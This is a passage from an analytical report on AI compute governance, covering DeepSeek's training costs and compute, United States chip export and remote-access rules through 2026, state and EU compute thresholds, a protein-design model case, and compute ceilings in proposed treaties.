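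Ord agrees only in part. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not necessarily pessimistic about all compute governance, since it would still help to know where the chips are and who rents them. But in the October 2025 essay, he expects export controls, data centre monitoring and identity checks on cloud customers to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Training works best with all the chips in one place, while inference can run in many smaller data centres, and more companies can supply it.

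Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. A government that wants to run millions of AI agents for its army or its economy needs a huge number of chips, and export controls can limit how many it gets. But on the assumptions above, someone who wants one excellent answer needs only about 100 chips for 14 hours, and no realistic export control would prevent that.

Limits on the connections between chips, such as the transfer limit of October 2022 or the fixed groups of chips that Sastry and colleagues later discussed, hinder training across thousands of chips but do little to stop a user who sends the same question to many small groups of chips and picks the best answer. Limits on the total number or speed of chips still constrain that user.

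Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. Large training runs have few customers, who rent chips for months, while inference providers receive a constant stream of small requests, many of them from other software. Ansari observes that checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking training runs. He would keep thresholds as a first screen and add monitoring, verification and enforcement during inference. He found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for 15 of the 20 mechanisms he examined, though often not in a form that regulators could rely on.

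Even counting chips may understate how quickly inference is growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must have come from something other than more computing power, so a chip rule based on operations per second would not account for it.

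## DeepSeek's low-cost models

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 and said it cost $5.6 million to train. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which adds the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI had introduced with o1 four months earlier. R1 came close to o1 on public tests, and anyone could download its parameters. Some commentators concluded that chip restrictions had not worked.

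| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

These scores come from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which takes the o1 results from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. Epoch AI counted 11 tests with results for both models and found o1 ahead on six.

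### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek published far more about its training than American companies now do. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had adapted for China. It then trained R1, starting from the pre-trained V3, on 512 H800s. DeepSeek did not give the cost of this step until later in 2025, when an article in *Nature* put it at $294,000, CTV News reported.

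| Step | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

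The dollar figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so they don't show what DeepSeek paid or what the chips cost to buy. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues had assumed, the same chip-hours would cost $16 million. DeepSeek says the V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Heim and Huang, in a January 2025 essay, say it also leaves out staff, data and infrastructure. The R1 figure leaves out trials with a smaller model on A100 chips.

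These omissions are large for any developer. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, out of $5 billion on research compute. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of the total at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar to OpenAI's, the research behind V3 and R1 would have cost nearly $60 million. People who contrasted $5.6 million with the billions American companies spend were comparing one run with whole research budgets.

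### Counting the operations

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Epoch AI did the same calculation and rounded the result to 3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek's hardware figures are consistent with the estimate of the training run's compute. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 chip can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 2.664 million chip-hours could yield at most 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate is about 23% of that maximum, near the bottom of the range of chip utilization that Erben and colleagues consider normal. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had hidden its true costs, as some people suspected, and was instead puzzled that the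 run had been so expensive.

This low utilisation would have misled a cloud provider asked to report large training runs. If the provider knew only the chip-hours, it could have calculated only the upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and would have reported V3 as possibly above the European threshold.

The reinforcement learning for R1 added little to the total. Before DeepSeek published its figures, Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ operations for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and about $1 million for all of R1's training after V3. Epoch AI didn't know how many answers the model wrote in each training step, so it assumed 65,536, a number from an earlier DeepSeek paper. The actual number for R1-Zero was 512, over 10,400 steps. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, R1-Zero took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the estimate.

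However, the chip-hours were not a hundred times lower, so the chips must have run at around 1% of peak speed, when Epoch AI had thought even 5% unrealistically low. Estimates of the compute used in reinforcement learning can therefore be badly wrong if they rely on chip-hours alone. The error does not change R1's legal position. Even if the chips had run at peak speed for all of R1's 147,000 chip-hours, they would have added about 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a total of just over 4 × 10²⁴.

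### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. If each token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, pre-training on the same text would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European threshold. The design works well only if tokens are spread evenly across the experts, since overloaded experts delay the rest of the computation. After each training step, DeepSeek made overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

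DeepSeek also sped up training without reducing the number of operations, by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In theory, this doubles the speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Short numbers lose accuracy when a few values are much larger than the rest, so the engineers rescaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

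The H800's slow connections between chips were a particular problem for this design, because a token's experts are usually on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that, in the worst case, just one of the several data exchanges each token requires would have taken 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit, and limited each token to experts on at most four eight-chip machines.

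The result was about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each H800. The published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on unrestricted H100s, give almost the same rate. DeepSeek thus got normal output from restricted chips, and V3 was cheap to train because it needed about a twelfth as many operations as Meta's model.

DeepSeek economised on reinforcement learning too. A widely used method trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how good an answer will turn out to be. DeepSeek did without it by having the model write 16 answers to each question and comparing them with one another:

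advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made an answer more likely if it earned more reward than expected. The reward depended mainly on whether the answer was correct, which a program could check. R1-Zero learned this way without human-written examples of reasoning, and its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

V3 is also cheap to run. A model consults stored data about all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. DeepSeek compresses this data, which cuts the memory needed to 5–13% of the usual amount, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

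### The reaction of January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The fall suggested that investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says R1 arrived "contrary to what export controls promised". *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, makes the broader claim that cutting-edge AI no longer depends exclusively on massive computing resources and advanced chips.

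The broader claim is true but does little to weaken the case for compute governance, whose supporters had always named algorithms and data as inputs too. The claim about export controls is a more serious challenge, and its critics responded within days.

Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's 2018 post on compute and now ran its competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 fitted a familiar trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold each year. He also estimated that V3 was weaker than the American models developed a year before, by about as much as if their training budgets had been halved, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as they did. He said that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 was probably less than eight times cheaper and "on-trend at best".

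Amodei had a stake in the argument, because he ran a rival company and was campaigning for stricter export controls, and nobody outside Anthropic could check his figure for Sonnet. Public estimates partly support him. GPT-4 took perhaps 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and V3, released 21 months later, took a sixth as many. If the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of 3 each year, the lower of the two estimates by Ho and colleagues, a developer in December 2024 would have needed about a seventh of GPT-4's compute to match it. V3 used slightly more than that but was a stronger model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend.

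DeepSeek trained V3 with a twelfth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Even if efficiency gains cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 each year, they would explain only a 3.5-fold reduction in that time. Either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Meta was behind it. Epoch AI favoured the second explanation when it compared V3 with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and scored much lower. It pointed out that Llama lacked several of the design improvements that DeepSeek had adopted. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's software was still about six months behind that of the best American companies.

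Heim and Huang agreed that the saving was unsurprising. They expected the performance effect to follow as companies with larger clusters made the same gains. DeepSeek had published its methods in detail, so American companies could adopt them immediately.

### Distillation and the length of the lag

The press article *Flying high* reports that OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Amodei took no position on such reports. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training, and that all the data for that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

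That statement concerns one phase of training, and OpenAI did not publish evidence that outsiders could test. If V3 learned a good deal from OpenAI's models, some of its ability rests on compute that OpenAI paid for, and DeepSeek could not have trained it so cheaply without a leading developer's models to learn from. The EU's count of V3's training compute would be the same either way.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own models. It trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model, and later used about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning by R1's forerunners, to train six smaller models from the Chinese Qwen and American Llama families. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them for three passes takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek also published the smaller models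 and reported that they reasoned better than the original versions.

How far DeepSeek lagged depends on the measure. Amodei put V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, while R1 appeared 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. Amodei expected such short gaps to be temporary, because reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He thought followers would fall behind again once the leaders spent hundreds of millions. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took less than three months to match Grok 4 on one index in 2025, which is no evidence that the gap had widened by then.

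AI companies that trail the leaders and have little compute have good reason to focus on efficiency. Epoch AI found that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Companies with so little compute can save money by copying what the leaders have already shown to work. But the figures for research spending support this only weakly. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its compute to final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, while Zhipu AI did not.

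### What the case shows about thresholds

A developer who repeated DeepSeek's training of V3 and R1 would use far less compute than the European threshold and face no presumption of systemic risk, although R1 performed about as well as one of the strongest models of its day. The threshold can therefore miss highly capable models. Any threshold low enough to include V3 with some margin would also have included Google's PaLM, a far weaker model from 2022 that took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only a quarter less than V3.

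R1's test scores would have been an obvious reason for the European Commission to consider designating it despite its low compute. But DeepSeek published R1's parameters on the day it announced the model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Designating R1 after its release could have imposed duties on DeepSeek but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

DeepSeek's case does less damage to the idea of a threshold as an early warning. OpenAI reached R1's level of reasoning before DeepSeek did, and a successor to GPT-4 probably exceeded the European threshold. Regulators who examined o1 when it appeared would have had about four months before R1's release to decide whether its abilities would be dangerous if anyone with enough chips could use them. On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, which had given the American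 government a way to ask developers about such models.

### What the case shows about chip controls

V3 is strong evidence that the export rules of October 2022 did not stop a Chinese company from training a competitive model. Those rules allowed the H800, and DeepSeek got as much work out of each one as Meta got from an H100. Heim and Huang argued that serious restrictions began only in October 2023, when the American government restricted the H800 too, and that DeepSeek was still using chips bought earlier. On this view, the restrictions would be tested when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres.

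Nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many chips it had. The company had publicly acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, and the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Heim and Huang repeated the number as a reported cluster of H800s. Amodei, citing Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, described it as a mixture of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s that Nvidia could still sell to China. Any H100s would have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules. Amodei reasoned that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but were unlikely to hide $100 billion worth, and that the most powerful AI would require millions of chips. If so, the controls could still matter for the largest projects even though they had not stopped V3.

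Asked about raising money in the July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Heim and Huang also cite his remark that Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones. He attributed this to inefficient methods, with model design and training doubling the computing power needed and the use of data doubling it again. The remark is therefore evidence of a gap in software, which DeepSeek went on to narrow, rather than a shortage of chips.

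Export controls may limit the use of models more than their training, since Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their compute to serve users. DeepSeek's efficiency somewhat weakens this effect. It charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, and Epoch AI assumed that DeepSeek was selling close to cost. However, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that DeepSeek published an analysis in February 2025 reporting a profit margin of 545%. If that is right, DeepSeek needed very little hardware to produce each answer.

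Leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors circulated in late July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. He thought those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei hardware and expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now.

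The minutes are unofficial, but Liang reportedly paused a funding round in anger at the leak, which suggests they were at least partly accurate. If so, DeepSeek was still getting restricted chips nearly three years after the United States tightened its rules, and was still planning around their scarcity.

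## Compute limits in law and treaty proposals, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the United States dropped its reporting threshold for large training runs. Over the next two years, the federal government withdrew a worldwide system of chip licences and built a narrower one, while state legislators began to consider a developer's revenue as well as its compute. The European Commission kept its compute threshold, which some member states wanted to raise. People who want to halt the development of more powerful AI drafted treaties that would ban training above a compute ceiling.

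### The end of the federal reporting threshold

On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, ending its compute threshold. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which lists 78 orders and memoranda. In its opening paragraph, Trump objects to diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI, so he gave no reason that bears on whether the threshold had worked.

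In March 2025 President Trump notified Congress that he had revoked Biden's AI order, because that order had also amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The emergency stayed in effect.

### The diffusion rule

Five days before Trump took office, Biden's Commerce Department had issued another rule that used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes two main changes: revised controls on advanced chips and a new control on the weights, or parameters, of some closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the parameters private).

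The rule sorted chip buyers into three tiers by location, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Buyers in 19 low-risk places faced few restrictions. Buyers in 25 embargoed countries, including China, could get almost no chips. Everyone else could buy up to a limit.

*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the control on model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, whatever the destination, unless an exception applied. The Bureau would normally approve exports to low-risk destinations and refuse them elsewhere. The same threshold had already been used to decide which models developers had to report. The rule used it for export control, with the aim of keeping strong models out of rivals' hands, and did not require anyone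 to examine what those models could do.

The threshold could also rise without a new decision. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If a company published the parameters of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. Guarding a model's parameters has little point when anyone can download better ones, but the number of training operations is a poor measure of which model is better, as DeepSeek's V3 had just shown. The exemption made little difference at first, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, was trained with only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which was below the existing threshold.

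On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it. Several large American technology firms had publicly criticised the rule, though some AI companies supported it.

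The 2022 and 2023 chip controls on China stayed in force. On the same day, the Bureau warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips and about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. Mondaq describes the announcement as a change of strategy rather than a broad retreat.

### Selling the H200 to China

The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump, after meeting President Xi Jinping, said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and has about the same processing score. That score, nearly 16,000, is more than three times the October 2023 limit.

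In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse such exports and began judging them case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those that passed through the United States. Kessler said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for them, arguing that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. CSET's analysts had also warned in 2020 against cutting off chips while China could still buy the machines to make its own.

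By 11 May 2026, the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to figures from a House of Representatives committee reported in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

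Those approvals are large relative to any training threshold. At 40% utilisation, 879,868 H200s working together would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. That is about 430 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The US had spent years trying to keep such chips out of China, but by late 2026 China's government was itself restricting H200 imports because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

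On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The company gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before in a scandal involving an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. The United States still banned exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

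Some of the banned chips may have reached Chinese developers anyway. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This is better evidence than rumours of smuggling, because others can repeat the test on the same files. The test cannot show how many chips a developer had or where they were, and a Chinese company might have rented them abroad.

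### The rule on rented computing power

The first chip controls did not cover renting access to chips, and the government took four years to close that gap. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to computing power with a total processing score above 12 million. The limit also applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries on the same restricted list, such as Russia and Iran.

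The Bureau has used this score for single chips since 2022, and the rule adds it up over all the chips a customer can reach. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a calculation that a total of 12 million equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. At the same rate per chip, 750 H100s would need nearly five months. The rule therefore slows but does not stop a Chinese company that wants to train a model like V3 on rented chips. It does much less to limit a customer who wants very good answers to a few questions, because heavy inference on so few questions needs far fewer chips.

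The rule ignores what the customer computes, with one exception for recommendation software of the kind that online shops and social networks use.

Enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers, as Egan and Heim proposed for American cloud providers in 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A data centre that later begins to rent installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission, and one that was already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence.

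The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It also tightens the checks on factories that make chips for lesser-known designers. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, eighteen months after the government dropped its plans to enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removes the control on model weights. The repeal also removes the 10²⁶ threshold attached to that control.

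At the end of 2026, American law therefore allowed a Chinese company to buy H200s with a licence, and also required a licence before a data centre in Malaysia could rent it more than 750 of them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". The policy was odd because a government that mainly wanted to know who was training what would have reason to prefer renting, since a data centre operator can track usage and cut off the customer.

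### Company size as a trigger

The federal government dropped its training threshold, but the states kept the number and added a criterion for the company itself. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, had given the reasoning in autumn 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He called the threshold in Biden's order "a plausible first draft" because he took its aim to be getting four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, to tell the government their plans. For that short-term purpose, any threshold above everyone else's models would do.

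Ball thought the same threshold would fail in a law that imposed real costs because it would catch startups as compute got cheaper, while a higher threshold would miss capable models as methods improved. He doubted that California's vetoed bill, which its supporters had written for the next generation of models, would have covered OpenAI's o1-preview. He also expected developers to learn to spread training over several sites, making its full scale harder for a government to see.

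If a compute threshold is really a way to single out a few companies, a law can regulate those companies directly. In June 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The rules would apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very large annual spending on AI research and development, and would cover each company's conduct as a whole. Ball had changed his mind more about what should replace compute thresholds than about the thresholds themselves.

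Their proposal deals well with GPT-5, which a threshold of 10²⁶ could have missed while covering the weaker GPT-4.5. A rule that applies to OpenAI covers both models. It also covers work inside the company before any release, and a developer cannot escape it by spending less on training one model. The proposal does not deal with DeepSeek, whose reported spending was small, or with a specialised laboratory that has a dangerous biological model.

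California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Act calls a company a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

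New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and applies from January 2027. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also uses both compute and company revenue.

The compute threshold stays fixed under SB 53's revenue test, whereas it would have risen under SB 1047's cost test as chips got cheaper. SB 53 also explicitly counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

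But the California and New York laws consider a company's revenue only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A firm with $10 billion in revenue and a strong model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is outside both laws unless it has also trained a model above that threshold. Even for a covered company, the main duties concern its frontier models, so a successor trained with less compute can fall outside them. The states used revenue to spare small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted company size to replace the compute threshold, but neither state made that change.

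### The European threshold under pressure

The European Commission instead expanded its use of compute thresholds. The AI Act's duties on documentation and copyright apply to "general-purpose" models, but the Act defines the term loosely, with a recital that mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The older threshold of 10²⁵ operations stayed in place.

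| Training compute | Status of a language model under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Not normally a general-purpose model |
| More than 10²³ | General-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright |
| More than 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with duties to evaluate and reduce it |

In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany already wanted to raise the upper threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about catastrophic risks, was among the experts who supported a revision. They also wanted a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, although the Act already lets developers contest it. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to handle the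 question separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law because it can change the threshold by a delegated act.

The following month, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies that together cover most of the alternatives Hooker and her opponents had argued about. One is on training compute. Others propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities, judge a model by its reach among users, use safety benchmarks, and decide from a modified model's behaviour whether it counts as a new model. Outside experts had worked on the studies since September 2024, so the Commission was gathering evidence on replacements for compute thresholds while its officials were still writing the guidelines.

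In their study on compute in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that regulators review the threshold regularly, with continuing advice from expert groups.

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and member states had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

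The growing number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP explains the urgency. In mid-2024 outsiders could name five, three of them based on estimates. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and a range of 45 to 148 for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A single developer that releases several versions a year can account for many of these models.

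The forecasts also show that a single increase would achieve little. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would remove somewhat more than half of the models expected to be covered by 2028, if Kumar and Manning are right, and would allow for only about 20 months of growth in training runs. Granting France and Germany's request would reduce the burden on European companies for a while, but it would also exempt models with abilities that were at the frontier when the Act passed. Nobody has shown that those abilities are harmless, though the wide use of such models since 2023 has given regulators more evidence than they had then.

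The Act's other parts changed faster. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The compute threshold, which had mostly triggered paperwork, now also determined who could face these penalties.

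### A biological model below the line

The Commission may also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) proposes one candidate. ESM3 is a protein-design model that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make some of the steps towards a biological weapon easier, though they cite other researchers who think that today's biological tools add little to the real danger.

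The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, even though the Act lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs it should consider. The guidelines reserve general-purpose status mainly for models that generate language, on the ground that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. They give models of physical systems as an example of what does not qualify. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, however much compute went into it. They point out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

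One of their figures needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the training compute of the smallest ESM3, the open version with 1.4 billion parameters, and conclude that it is ten times above the lower line. The standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The larger number fits the 98-billion-parameter version if it was trained on a little more than two passes over the data. The open version, which anyone can copy, probably took well under 10²³ operations to train. If so, adding protein models to the category would still leave that version of ESM3 below the compute threshold. The largest version would have been far above the 10²³ threshold that Biden's order set for biological models, and no American or European threshold now covers it.

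### Ceilings proposed for a treaty

Laws use compute to determine who must answer questions, but several groups that regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity want an international agreement that uses it to prohibit building some systems altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and finds that four set numerical limits. These four, all published in 2025, are a "pause button" for AI proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

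| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | None | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second |

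The lowest and highest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have forbidden Google's PaLM in 2022 and DeepSeek's V3 in 2024. A ceiling of 10²⁷ is about five times the rough estimate for GPT-4.5, so the leading companies would have taken about 14 months to reach it from there at the usual rate of growth.

The gap reflects different guesses about how fast methods will improve. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will need 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If the requirement falls twentyfold a year, which was MIRI's best guess in 2025, that will take a little over two years. A low ceiling allows more time before better methods make a dangerous model possible under it, though nobody can predict how much. It also bans training runs that developers have already completed many times without catastrophe.

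The limits on clusters help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so Scher and colleagues can leave smaller clusters alone with little risk that one breaks the ban. The same 16 chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in 18 days. Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which Biden's order required a report, is far looser. A cluster running at that limit could reach his training ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in under ten months.

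### Why proposals for a halt still rely on compute

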